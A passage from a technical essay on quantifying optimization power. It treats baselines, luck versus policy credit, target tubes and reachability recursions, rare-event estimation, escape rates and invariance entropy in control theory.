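The human figure uses an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences and a guess that about 10⁷ of them are exemplary, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. The baseline treats all interpretable sentences as equally likely. The expert is assumed to hit the exemplary set almost every time, so p is close to 1 and the lift is roughly the number of interpretable sentences divided by the number of exemplary ones. Chattopadhyay allows for 10⁶ to 10⁸ exemplary sentences, which would make the human figure ten times higher at the low end of that range and ten times lower at the high end.

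The choice of baseline has a larger effect. The same expert would have a lift of about 10¹³⁶ over random strings of 100 letters and spaces, but only 999 over a competent writer who produces an exemplary sentence once in a thousand tries, which is within the range for the multi-stage controller. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the result, and regards the choice of baseline as part of what makes the measurement meaningful. That is reasonable for comparing two writers on one task, but it does not support a single scale for writers and controllers, whose figures come from different baselines and different targets.

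The GPT-5 figure is also weak because it comes from the entropy rate of the text, which measures how unpredictable each character is given the ones before. Chattopadhyay estimated 0.74 bits per character for 197 samples of GPT-5 prose and 0.77 for 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works. Over a sentence of 100 characters, the difference of 0.03 becomes the factor of 2³ = 8 in the table. Using the books' median of 0.78 instead of their mean would halve the GPT-5 figure. More seriously, entropy does not measure quality. Random letters have about 4.75 bits per character, so the same formula, with its error term set to zero as for GPT-5, would rate them about 2³⁹⁸ times better than the expert. Chattopadhyay warns that more entropy need not mean more lift, since raising the randomness of a language model eventually produces nonsense.

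Maxwell's demon is a hypothetical being that lowers the entropy of a gas by sorting its molecules by speed. Its baseline is better founded, because physics gives the probability of a spontaneous fall in entropy. The example uses a fall of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, which would happen spontaneously with a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁴⁶. This figure leaves out the entropy that the demon must produce elsewhere by measuring, storing and erasing information.

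### Winning a lottery

Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and it wins. If E is "the ticket wins", the history scores 23.3 bits, although the buyer did nothing more skilful than the losers did. The score correctly measures how surprising the win was, but surprise alone is not evidence of control.

Part of the problem disappears when one scores the policy instead of the history. If the baseline is also someone who buys one ticket, then p = δ and all three credits are 0. Someone who buys all ten million tickets has p = 1 and a log ratio of 23.3 bits, which is fair, since the purchase guarantees the win. In general, the score of a success splits into two parts:

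−log₂ δ = log₂(p/δ) + log₂(1/p).

The first term on the right is the policy's contribution, and the second is the luck that remained. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that games range from fair roulette, which no intelligence can influence, through blackjack to chess. Every bet on a single number in roulette has the same chance of winning, so the whole score of a win is luck.

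Most systems lie between roulette and chess. Suppose the only control over the IN/OUT system is a lever that raises the chance of entering from 0.01 to 0.05 per step. The best policy is to hold the lever down throughout, which gives a 0.28 probability of being IN at step 10. If the system is IN at that step, the history scores 3.94 bits, of which 2.09 come from the lever and 1.85 from luck. No policy in this environment can contribute more than 2.09 bits.

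This limit also affects the conditioning result. By the chain rule, a path law is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for what follows. Conditioning on E can change both. For example, conditioning the baseline on a lottery win changes the probabilities of the balls the machine draws, which no ticket buyer can do. KL control avoids this problem because its controller sets the transition probabilities directly. For an agent that only chooses actions, −log₂ P₀(E) is a lower bound on the change needed to guarantee E, and there may be no policy that reaches the bound or guarantees E at all.

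The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline never buys a ticket, δ is 0, and a buyer has an infinite log ratio and an infinite lift even before the draw. If the baseline buys a ticket one time in a hundred, someone who always buys has a log ratio of 6.64 bits and a lift of 99. These numbers measure the decision to buy, but they seem odd as credit for a goal the buyer will almost certainly miss. The KL divergence here is about 0.0000005 bits, which is closer to how people usually view buying a lottery ticket.

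### Ranking policies instead of histories

Ranking policies by expected utility also removes the effect of luck. A policy's score is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy has at least the same expected utility. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he speaks of plans with "improbably" high expected utility, for cases in which one knows the utility function and the probable consequences of each plan. In a lottery where every number has the same chance, all policies that buy one ticket have the same expected utility, so the winner's policy scores 0 among them.

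The approach also answers a commenter's objection to the measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and another beside it delivers a taco. If only the outcome is scored, pressing the first button may count as far more optimization than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press. When the policy is scored instead, choosing the better button counts as 1 bit, because a random press does as well half the time.

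However, the score now depends on how one draws a random policy. In the lever example, suppose a policy specifies for each of the ten steps whether to pull the lever if the system is OUT. There are 1,024 such policies, and pulling every time is the best, so it scores 10 bits if all are equally likely. It would still score 10 bits if the lever raised the chance of entry only from 0.01 to 0.0101. Allowing a choice at every half-step would double the score to 20 bits. This method replaces the baseline over histories with a baseline over policies, which is just as open to dispute.

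Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, proposed in 2020 to weight policies by their complexity. A policy counts as likely if a short program can carry it out with little computation, and as rare if it needs a long program or a great deal of computation. She noted that if the goal and the agent's beliefs are fixed, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. "Always pull the lever" is a very short program, so it scores few bits however many steps there are. Playing excellent chess scores many, provided that computation counts as well as length, because a program that searches every possible game is short but would take impossibly long to run.

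When the goal is unknown, Kosoy's measure uses the goal and beliefs that make the policy look most directed. The score is the complexity of the simplest policy that does equally well, minus the complexity of that goal and those beliefs. This subtraction excludes contrived explanations, because the goal "do exactly what this policy does" is about as complex as the policy itself and so gives a score near 0. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 research programme, develops a version that measures complexity by the length of the shortest program and ignores running time. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. She conjectures, but has not proved, that policies built from random coin flips almost always score low, however long their descriptions are.

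The predictive score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also excludes luck. In the lottery, assuming that a buyer wants to win doesn't help predict which number they will pick, so their choice of number scores 0 whether or not it wins.

Scoring a history requires only P₀ and E, but measuring a policy also requires knowing which actions were available, what each would have led to, and what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. An observer who sees one winning ticket cannot tell whether the buyer was lucky or had bribed the operator of the draw, because the two histories may look the same on every record the observer has. Only repeated draws or an inspection of the machine would reveal the difference in p.

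## Reaching a region by a deadline, and regions that change with time

Many goals have to be met by a deadline T rather than at one particular step. A courier who has to deliver a parcel by Friday, for example, can deliver it on Wednesday. The event to score is then that the system enters the target region at some step up to T. The first step at which a history enters the region is its *hitting time*, τ, and the probability that τ is at most T is the region's *time-bounded reachability*.

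An untouched IN/OUT system misses the deadline only if it fails to enter at every one of the T steps, which happens with probability 0.99^T. Therefore

P₀(τ ≤ T) = 1 − 0.99^T.

Entering the region by step 10 has a baseline probability of 0.096 and scores 3.39 bits. Entering by step 100 scores 0.66 bits, and entering by step 1,000 scores less than 0.0001 bits, since an untouched system almost always gets there by then. As T grows, the score for being in the region at exactly step T levels off at 3.32 bits, while the score for entering by step T falls toward 0, because a visit that ended long ago still meets the deadline.

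A goal of this kind has a separate score for each deadline. If circumstances fix the deadline, as when a drug works only if the patient gets it within an hour, one score is enough. Otherwise, one can rank histories by hitting time, with earlier arrivals ranking higher. The histories that do at least as well as a given one are those that enter no later, so a history with hitting time τ scores −log₂(1 − 0.99^τ). Of the four histories tabulated in the first section, the two that enter at step 1 score 6.64 bits, the one that enters at step 10 scores 3.39, and the one that first enters at step 100 scores 0.66.

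This ordering rewards speed without a separate term for it. Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing optimization power by time requires deciding how many bits a step is worth, and here the baseline determines that. Arriving at step 1 instead of step 2 adds 0.99 bits, step 9 instead of step 10 adds 0.14, and step 99 instead of step 100 adds less than 0.01. These figures reflect how rarely an untouched system arrives so early, which may have little to do with how much anyone values an early arrival. If the parcel is equally useful on any day before Friday, the plain deadline is the better test. As with Altair's coins, an untouched system scores above zero on average, here about 1.4 bits.

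### A region for every step

A deadline only rules out lateness, but a parcel can also come too early, and an aircraft on approach must stay inside a corridor that narrows all the way to the runway. Control theorists, who study how to steer systems with inputs, describe such goals with a *time-indexed target*, or *target tube*: a sequence of regions R₀, R₁, …, R_N, one for each step. A history succeeds if its state at step k lies in R_k for every k from 0 to N. If a step has no restriction, its region is the whole state space. "Tube" has another meaning in Mitchell (2020), *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution*, where a backward reach tube is the set of states from which a controller can reach a target at some time within an interval.

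The score of a tube is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of staying inside it. One could add up the probabilities of all the histories that do so, but their number can double with every step. A backward recursion gives the same answer with far less work. Let V_k(x) be the probability that the system stays inside the tube from step k to step N, given that its state at step k is x. At the last step,

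V_N(x) = 1 if x lies in R_N, and 0 otherwise.

At every earlier step,

V_k(x) = Σ P(y|x) V_{k+1}(y), summed over every next state y, if x lies in R_k, and 0 otherwise.

P(y|x) is the baseline probability of moving from x to y. The calculation starts at the end because a state's prospects depend only on those of the states that can follow it.

Suppose the IN/OUT system must be IN at steps 2 and 3 and may be anywhere before that.

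| Step | Allowed region | V if the system is IN | V if the system is OUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | IN | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | IN | 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.91 | 0 |
| 1 | IN or OUT | 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.8281 | 0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0091 |
| 0 | IN or OUT | 0.91 × 0.8281 + 0.09 × 0.0091 = 0.7544 | 0.01 × 0.8281 + 0.99 × 0.0091 = 0.0173 |

The value for OUT at step 2 is 0 because a system that is OUT then has already left the tube, even though it could be IN at step 3. The system starts OUT, so its baseline probability of success is 0.0173, and success scores 5.85 bits. A system that started IN would score only 0.41 bits for succeeding. For a hundred steps, the recursion takes about 400 multiplications, while there are about 10³⁰ possible histories.

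To find the best policy, one chooses at each state and step the action u with the best prospects:

V*_k(x) = max over u of Σ P(y|x, u) V*_{k+1}(y), if x lies in R_k, and 0 otherwise.

The maximizing actions together form the policy. The lever from the previous section raises the chance of entering from 0.01 to 0.05. In the tube above, the best policy is to pull it whenever the system is OUT, which raises the probability of success from 0.0173 to 0.0846.

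Now suppose the system must be OUT at steps 1 and 2 and IN at step 3, like a courier who must not arrive before someone is home. At step 2, pulling the lever is best, because it gives a 0.05 chance of success, against 0.01 without it. At step 1, pulling it would risk an early entry. The chance of success is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 with the lever and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 without it, so it is better not to pull. The same is true at step 0. This policy succeeds with probability 0.0490, compared with 0.0451 for pulling at every step and 0.0098 for the baseline. The best action therefore depends on the step as well as the state, but the only part of the earlier history that matters is whether the system has already left the tube.

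### Goals that fit in a tube, and one that needs help

If every region in the sequence is the same, the goal is to stay safe, which the next section covers. If the last region is the target and all the others are the whole space, the goal is to be in the target at the final step. If the earlier regions exclude some dangerous states and the last region is the target, this is a *reach-avoid* problem, such as docking a spacecraft at a set time without hitting the station on the way.

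The recursion does not apply as directly to reaching a target at any step up to a deadline, because the system need not be in the target at any particular step. For a goal without dangerous states, one can instead compute the probability of missing the deadline. A history misses the deadline if it stays OUT throughout, so the recursion with R_k = {OUT} gives 0.99^T, and subtracting this from 1 gives the time-bounded reachability. The best policy for arriving is the one that makes staying OUT least likely.

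If there are also dangerous states, the recursion needs a third case. V_k(x) is 1 if x is in the target, 0 if x is dangerous, and the usual sum otherwise. Alternatively, one can add the permanent mark described in the section on combining scores, which records that the system has reached its target. If the system can receive the mark only when it has not yet entered a dangerous state, the goal fits in a tube again, because the system only has to carry the mark at step N.

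If a system can break down permanently before reaching IN, the score for reaching IN stays above zero however long the deadline is. Suppose that at each step an OUT system can also break down permanently with probability 0.02. The baseline probability of entering IN by step T is then (1 − 0.97^T)/3. At a deadline of 10 steps this is 0.088, worth 3.51 bits, which is close to the earlier figure. With longer deadlines the probability approaches one third instead of 1, so the score never drops below 1.58 bits, even without a deadline, because an untouched system breaks down before reaching IN two times out of three.

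### From guarantees to probabilities

The first work on target tubes in control theory did not use probabilities. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) studied systems whose disturbances are unknown but stay within given limits. They treated control as a game against an opponent who picks each disturbance to push the system out of the tube. The controller succeeds only if it can keep the system inside the tube against every allowed disturbance. Bertsekas and Rhodes had in mind problems such as spacecraft re-entry and chemical processes, where a state must never enter a critical region.

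Their method also runs backward, but with sets instead of probabilities. It shrinks the next step's region by the largest possible disturbance, finds all the states from which some control input leads into the shrunken set, and keeps those that also lie in the current step's region.

An example tube from *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) shows how this works. At each step a position x becomes x + u + w, where the controller chooses u between −0.1 and 0.1, and w is a disturbance. At step k the position must lie within 0.6^k of zero, so the allowed distance shrinks from 1 at the start to 0.078 at step 5. Suppose, as Bertsekas and Rhodes would, that w is bounded, here by 0.05 in either direction. To be sure of ending within 0.078, the controller must bring x + u to within 0.028 of zero, which it can do from any position within 0.128. Each step further back adds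 0.1 for the control and subtracts 0.05 for the disturbance, so the distances are 0.178, 0.228, 0.278 and, at the start, 0.328. From any start within 0.328 of zero the controller can guarantee success, and from any start further out disturbances within the bound can make it fail. If w could reach 0.08, more than the 0.078 allowed at step 5, the controller could not guarantee success from any start.

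The method gives a yes or no for each starting state, which suits a reactor that must never overheat but provides no scale for an optimization score. The lever in the IN/OUT system guarantees nothing, so a policy that uses it fails this test, just as doing nothing does.

Probabilities came into the recursion later. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, studied systems that combine continuous quantities with a choice of operating modes. They gave one backward recursion for a fixed policy, another for the best policy, and a dual version that computes the probability of ever leaving the region. They also noted that the region can differ from step to step. For example, to make a system settle near an operating point, one can require it to stay in a region that shrinks towards that point.

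Their example is a pair of rooms, each with its own heater, where at most one heater can run at a time. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees for 60 steps of ten minutes, while the surroundings are at 6 degrees. A command to change the heater setting works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1 and selects the wrong setting with probability 0.1. From some starting temperatures, the best policy succeeds with probability at least 0.97. Abate and colleagues found that the best action at a given temperature hardly changes with time until the last few steps, so a controller that ignores the time step does almost as well. They also suggested limiting the number of switches by adding a counter to the state, which stores part of the history there, as described in the section on combining scores.

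*Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extended the framework to reach-avoid problems. Vinod and Oishi then put the general tube into probabilistic form, with safety and reaching a target at the final time as special cases. In their version of the shrinking tube, w is normally distributed with variance 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.032). They computed the best-policy recursion on a grid of 201 positions and found the set of starting positions from which some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8. They call such a set a stochastic reach set.

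### What limits the computation

A grid of 201 points is small, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With the same spacing, a state with four coordinates needs 1.6 billion points, and one with forty needs about 10⁹². Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018) point out in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* that the standard recursion requires grids for the inputs and disturbances as well as the state. They report that earlier alternatives to the grid had handled at most ten dimensions and needed a lot of memory and time.

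Vinod and Oishi avoid the grid by using the shape of the stochastic reach set. They prove that this set is convex (without holes or dents) if the system is linear, the regions and the set of inputs are convex, and the disturbance has a well-behaved density, such as a normal one. One can then start from a point inside the set, search outward in several directions for its edge, and join the edge points. Because the set is convex, everything inside the resulting shape belongs to it, even if the search stops early and gives a smaller shape.

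They tested the method on chains of integrators, in which each coordinate accumulates the next one and the input acts on the last. With two coordinates and ten steps, their method took about 10 seconds for each probability level, while the grid took under 6. With forty coordinates the grid was impossible, and the new method took 12 to 15 minutes on a laptop. That run covered only five steps and searched in eight directions, so it may have found only a small part of the true set. Another test, in which a simple vehicle was steered for 50 steps through a tube of boxes along a curved path, took 30 seconds.

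The method is fast because it makes two approximations. It fixes all the inputs in advance, so the controller cannot react to disturbances and its probability of success is at most that of the best policy. It also bounds the chance of failure by adding up the chances of violating each constraint, which counts some failures more than once. In the vehicle test, the computed probability at the edge of the set was on average 0.13 lower than the simulated one.

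Gleason and colleagues drop the convexity requirement by returning to the sets of Bertsekas and Rhodes. They choose a bounded set that contains most disturbances and find the starts from which a controller can guarantee success against every disturbance in it. The probability of success from those starts is at least the probability that all the disturbances fall in the set. In the shrinking tube, each disturbance w stays within 0.05 with probability 0.886, so all five do with probability 0.546. The best policy therefore succeeds with at least that probability from any start within 0.328. A wider bound of 0.0777 raises the guarantee to 0.93, but only for starts within 0.19. The true probability at a distance of 0.3 is about 0.986, so the bound of 0.546 is safe but loose. Gleason and colleagues tighten the bounds by combining several disturbance sets. Their method's operations on many-sided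 shapes become slow in high dimensions.

Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020), in *SReachTools Kernel Module*, instead treat the system as a black box, estimate its transitions by regression on observed ones, and use the estimates in the backward recursion. The method covers both arrival by a deadline and arrival at the final step. It computes probabilities for a fixed policy, as a baseline requires, even when the controller is a neural network. In their largest test, a model of a swarm of quadrotor aircraft with more than a million state variables, an approximate version took 45 seconds with 1,000 observations. However, the test covered only one time step and the swarm consisted of copies of the same aircraft, so it provides little evidence about long histories of complicated systems.

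### Estimating very small probabilities

An error of 0.01 is acceptable for most purposes when the success probability is 0.9, but it is 100 times larger than a baseline probability of 0.0001. Hard goals have baseline probabilities that small or smaller, and when the recursion takes too much computation, one has to estimate them by simulation.

The simplest method runs the untouched system n times and counts the successes. If the true probability δ is small, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nδ), where nδ is the expected number of successes. A hundred successes give an error of about 10 percent, which changes the score by only about 0.14 bits. Even an error by a factor of two changes it by only one bit, however rare the event. But when the event is rare, it can take many runs to see any successes at all. An untouched system is IN at every step from 10 to 110 with a probability of 5.2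 × 10⁻⁶, as the section on combining scores showed, so collecting a hundred successes takes about 19 million runs. With 10,000 runs there is a 95 percent chance of seeing none, which would make the estimate of δ 0 and the estimated score infinite. Seeing no successes in 10,000 runs implies only that δ is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the score is probably at least 11.7 bits.

*Importance splitting* breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. One runs the system to a first checkpoint, records the fraction of runs still on course, starts new runs from the states the survivors reached, continues to the next checkpoint, and so on. The product of the fractions is an estimate of δ. In the example, the checkpoints could be steps 10, 35, 60, 85 and 110. The chance of being IN at step 10 is 0.065, and the chance of staying IN for each further stretch of 25 steps is 0.095. The 17.5-bit event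 becomes one stage of 3.9 bits and four of 3.4 bits. With 10,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 7 percent, or 0.1 bits. Plain simulation would need some 36 million full runs for the same accuracy.

This example is unusually favourable because all survivors are in the same state, IN. In a richer system survivors differ, and if only a few survive a stage, all later runs descend from them and share whatever is unusual about their states. The checkpoints also have to measure progress towards the goal. The ideal measure is V, the probability of eventual success, but if we already knew V we would not need to estimate it.

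*Importance sampling* simulates a different system in which the event is common, and corrects for the change. If the altered system has path law Q, then

δ = Σ Q(h) × P₀(h)/Q(h), summed over every history h in E.

So one draws histories from Q, gives each success the weight P₀(h)/Q(h) and each failure the weight 0, and averages the weights. Suppose the altered system behaves normally until step 10 and then leaves IN with probability 0.01 instead of 0.09. It succeeds in about 2.4 percent of runs, and each success has a weight of (0.91/0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00022. The product is again 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, and 50,000 runs are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percent. The ideal Q is the baseline conditioned on E, which is also the smallest change that guarantees success, as the previous section showed. Every run then succeeds and has a weight of exactly δ, so a single run would be enough. But constructing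 that law requires V, so in practice one looks for a Q close to it.

A bad choice of Q can give a wrong estimate without any sign of trouble. Suppose we want the probability of being IN at step 100 and, to make success more common, simulate a system that never leaves IN. The runs then omit every history that enters IN, leaves and returns. The estimate settles at 0.046 instead of 0.1, and the score comes out as 4.45 bits instead of 3.32. More runs make the wrong answer look more precise. An omission of this kind always makes δ too small, which makes the optimizer look better than it is.

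Errors in the baseline model can matter more than sampling errors. If the true chance of leaving IN were 0.08 instead of 0.09, the score for being IN from step 10 to step 110 would drop by about 1.6 bits. This error grows with the length of the history, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it.

### Turning a reachability result into a score

Running the recursion for the baseline gives δ, which determines the score of a success. To score a policy, we run the recursion for that policy to get p and apply one of the credits compared in the previous section. For the lever, pulling whenever the system is OUT is the best policy at every deadline.

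| Deadline | Baseline probability | Score of a success | Probability with the lever | Log ratio | Binary KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 6.64 bits | 0.050 | 2.32 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 10 | 0.096 | 3.39 bits | 0.401 | 2.07 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 30 | 0.260 | 1.94 bits | 0.785 | 1.59 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.66 bits | 0.994 | 0.65 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.00 bits | 1.000 | 0.00 bits | 0.00 bits |

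The log ratio falls steadily as the deadline grows, but the divergence peaks at 0.91 bits for a deadline of about 42 steps. With a much shorter deadline even the lever usually fails, and with a much longer one the baseline usually succeeds. A single run gives an observer the most evidence about whether someone is working the lever when the deadline is near the peak.

Control theorists usually report only p*, the probability of success under the best policy. For a fixed start and tube, the policy that maximizes p also maximizes the log ratio, because δ does not depend on the policy. But comparing starts or goals can give different results under the two measures. In Vinod and Oishi's shrinking tube, the best policy steers as close to zero as the inputs allow, and it succeeds with probability about 0.986 from a start at either 0 or 0.3. Without control, a system that starts at 0 stays in the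 tube with probability 0.73, so the controller adds only 0.44 bits. A system that starts at 0.3 would have to drift to the centre by chance, and it ends in the final region with probability 0.0008. Staying in the tube throughout is no more likely than that, so the controller adds more than 10 bits. A stochastic reach set contains both starts and does not distinguish between them.

The same gap is larger for the two heated rooms. If both heaters stayed off, even rooms that started at 22 degrees would cool to about 12 after ten hours. With the disturbances that Abate and colleagues assume, the chance that both rooms would still be above 17.5 degrees is less than one in ten billion. A success therefore scores more than 33 bits, and the best policy gets nearly all of them from a start where its chance of success is 0.97. Their figures give the 0.97 but not the chance without heating, because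 an engineer keeping the rooms warm doesn't need it.

Anyone who does want the score has to check whether each approximation is too high or too low. Methods for verifying safety are designed to be cautious, so they often compute a lower bound on the probability of success. A lower bound on p also keeps the score cautious, but a lower bound on the baseline probability δ can give the optimizer too much credit. Vinod and Oishi compared their method with StocHy, a grid-based tool that also gives lower bounds, on a system with no control input, so the results were in effect baseline probabilities. With three or more coordinates, StocHy's bounds became trivial at the grid sizes they tried. A lower bound of 0 is acceptable when verifying safety, but using it as δ would make the score infinite. A cautious score needs an upper bound on δ. The method of Gleason and colleagues can supply one, since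 it also computes sets guaranteed to contain every start with a given chance of success.

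## Staying in a region

A night watchman, a thermostat and a dam all keep a system in a region it already occupies. In the terms of the previous section, the goal is a target tube with the same region at every step, and the backward recursion gives the probability of success for any window of time. But this work has no natural last step, so it is more useful to know how fast the score grows as the window gets longer.

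An untouched IN/OUT system that is IN stays IN for the next step with probability 0.91, so each further step IN adds −log₂ 0.91, or 0.136 bits, to the score. Being IN from step 10 to step 110 scores 17.55 bits, of which the hundred steps of staying contribute 13.61. Unlike the score for a single step, this score grows without limit as the stay gets longer.

### The escape rate

The *escape rate* of a region is the rate at which the baseline probability of never having left it decays. For a region with one state, it follows from the chance of staying for one more step. For a larger region, write the baseline's transition probabilities as a table, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and delete the rows and columns of the states outside the region. This leaves a matrix M whose rows can sum to less than 1, because some of the probability leads out. If the system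 can get from any state in the region to any other without leaving, and does not cycle through them in a fixed order, then for large T

P₀(never left after T steps) ≈ c × λᵀ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M and c depends on where the system started. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks some vector without turning it.) The escape rate is −log₂ λ bits per step. For IN, the matrix is the single number 0.91. For OUT it is 0.99, so staying OUT costs only 0.0145 bits per step, and a thousand steps OUT are about as improbable as 107 steps IN.

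Suppose that IN consists of two states, a centre and an edge. From the centre, the system stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it moves to the centre with probability 0.3, stays at the edge with probability 0.5 and leaves the region with probability 0.2. The rows of M are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5), its largest eigenvalue is 0.965, and the escape rate is 0.052 bits per step. A system that has stayed inside for a long time is at the centre with probability 0.82 and at the edge with probability 0.18, wherever it began. These probabilities are the *quasi-stationary distribution*. A long stay is 0.63 bits more improbable from the edge than from the centre. This difference does not grow with the length of the stay, because each further step adds 0.052 bits for either start.

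The escape rate lets us compare regions without choosing an end time, and it also gives a simple way to compare controllers. Suppose a latch lowers the chance of leaving IN from 0.09 to 0.01 per step. The escape rate falls from 0.136 to 0.0145 bits, so the log ratio between the latch's chance of success and the baseline's grows by 0.122 bits per step. Over 100 steps, the latch holds with probability 0.37, the log ratio is 12.2 bits, and the binary KL divergence is 4.0 bits. Over 1,000 steps, the log ratio reaches 122 bits, but the latch holds with probability only 0.00004, and the divergence is 0.005 bits. Should a device that will almost certainly fail score 122 bits? The one-in-a-million goal raised the same question earlier. Quoting the two escape rates avoids it, since neither depends on the number of steps.

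### Staying most of the time

Few real tasks require a perfect record. A contract for a computer service may promise 99 percent uptime, and a patient with a chronic illness may count a year with two bad weeks as a good one. For such tasks, the event to score is that the system spends at least a certain share of a long window in the region.

An untouched IN/OUT system spends a tenth of its time IN in the long run, so the probability of meeting a 10 percent target has a decay rate of zero per step. For a higher target, the probability again decays at a steady rate as the window grows. The theory of *large deviations* is the branch of probability theory that finds such rates. As the window grows, the most probable way for the baseline to produce the unusual result accounts for nearly all of that result's probability. Here, the system behaves throughout the window as though its two transition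 probabilities were different.

Suppose the target is half the time. Altered probabilities that give equal time in each state must make entering and leaving equally likely, with some probability x. By the argument about path laws in the section on whole histories, the price of the alteration is its KL divergence from the baseline, which is

½ d(x‖0.09) + ½ d(x‖0.01) bits per step.

The number of bits is lowest at x = 0.031, where it equals −log₂(√(0.09 × 0.01) + √(0.91 × 0.99)) ≈ 0.030. So an untouched system that spends half its time IN has probably entered at about three times its usual rate while OUT and left at about a third of its usual rate while IN, with visits averaging about 33 steps instead of 11.

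| Share of time IN | Cost per step | Cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.003 bits | 3 bits |
| 50% | 0.030 bits | 30 bits |
| 80% | 0.076 bits | 76 bits |
| 90% | 0.097 bits | 97 bits |
| 99% | 0.126 bits | 126 bits |
| 100% | 0.136 bits | 136 bits |

The last column leaves out a correction that grows much more slowly than the window, so its figures are rough for short windows. If the steps were independent, each with a 0.1 chance of being IN, being IN half the time would score 0.74 bits per step, about 24 times too high. Adding up the scores of separate steps produces this error.

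Allowing even a few lapses makes the goal noticeably less improbable. A system that may be OUT 1 percent of the time scores 7 percent less than one that may never leave, and one allowed 10 percent scores 29 percent less. But counting only the share of time spent OUT treats one outage of a hundred steps the same as a hundred outages of one step, which is a serious flaw if the system is a heart or a dam.

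### How much a controller has to know

An escape rate describes how rarely the baseline would stay in a region, but not what a controller has to do to keep the system there. A common measure of what the controller has to do is the *information rate*, the bits per unit time that flow from the system's state to the controller's actions. A bolt keeps a door shut without any information about who is pushing, but someone balancing a pole on one hand has to watch it constantly.

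The simplest case has no randomness. Suppose a position x doubles at every step and a controller adds a correction u, so that x becomes 2x + u. The controller must keep x between −1 and 1. If it learns only the sign of x, it can subtract 1 when x is positive and add 1 when x is negative, which keeps x in the region. One bit per step is therefore enough. It is also necessary, because each step doubles any uncertainty about x, and each bit can at most halve it.

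The *data-rate theorem* extends this to linear systems with many coordinates. A direction in which deviations grow by a factor a > 1 per step needs log₂ a bits per step, and the requirements for all such directions add up. In continuous time, the total is the sum of the positive real parts of the system's eigenvalues, in nats per unit time (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Directions in which deviations shrink by themselves need no information.

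In the doubling example without control, a position that starts at random between −1 and 1 is still in the region after T steps only if it started within 2⁻ᵀ of zero, which has probability 2⁻ᵀ. The escape rate is therefore one bit per step, the same as the information rate.

Most systems are not linear, and most regions are not intervals. Colonius and Kawan, in *Invariance Entropy for Control Systems* (2008), introduced a general measure for systems in continuous time. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) gives the version for discrete steps. Let Q be a region such that, from every state in it, some input leads to a state in its interior. Consider sets of input sequences, each fixed in advance for τ steps. A set is *spanning* if, for every starting state in Q, it contains a sequence that keeps the system in Q for all τ steps. Let r(τ, Q) be the size of the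 smallest spanning set. The *invariance entropy* of Q is the limit of

(1/τ) × log₂ r(τ, Q)

as τ grows. In the doubling example, one fixed sequence works only for starting positions within a stretch of width 2/2^τ, so it takes 2^τ sequences to cover the region, and the invariance entropy is one bit per step. The entropy is the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep the system in Q when it receives its observations through a limited channel.

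Colonius and Kawan proved that the invariance entropy is finite under their conditions, and that for linear systems with a bounded set of inputs it equals the sum of the real parts of the unstable eigenvalues, as in the data-rate theorem. For a nonlinear system near an equilibrium, the invariance entropy approaches that of the linear approximation as the region and the range of inputs shrink towards zero. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) deals with regions where no single linear approximation is enough, namely hyperbolic sets, on which nearby histories converge in some directions and diverge in others. These sets can be fractals, and the linear theorem does not account for the stability contained in their geometry.

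Ordinary invariance entropy requires the controller to keep the system arbitrarily close to Q, while the strict form requires it to keep the system inside Q. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (2026) gives an example in which the two differ even though the strict entropy is finite, so an engineer who allows even a tiny margin may need less data than one who requires the system to stay inside Q. The same example shows that the strict entropy can drop suddenly when the set of starting states changes by an arbitrarily small amount. These results settle general forms of two questions that Kawan raised more than fifteen years earlier.

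Fixed input sequences fail once there are disturbances, because a sequence chosen in advance cannot respond to them. Suppose the doubling position also receives a push w of up to 0.5 in either direction at each step. One bit per step is no longer enough, but two bits are. They tell the controller which quarter of the region holds x. Doubling stretches that quarter to a width of 1, and the correction centres it on zero, so even the largest push cannot move x out of the region. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) replaces the fixed sequences with rules that respond to what has happened so far. The resulting entropy is a tight lower bound on the data rate of any controller that is guaranteed to keep the state in the region, and without disturbances it reduces to the earlier definition.

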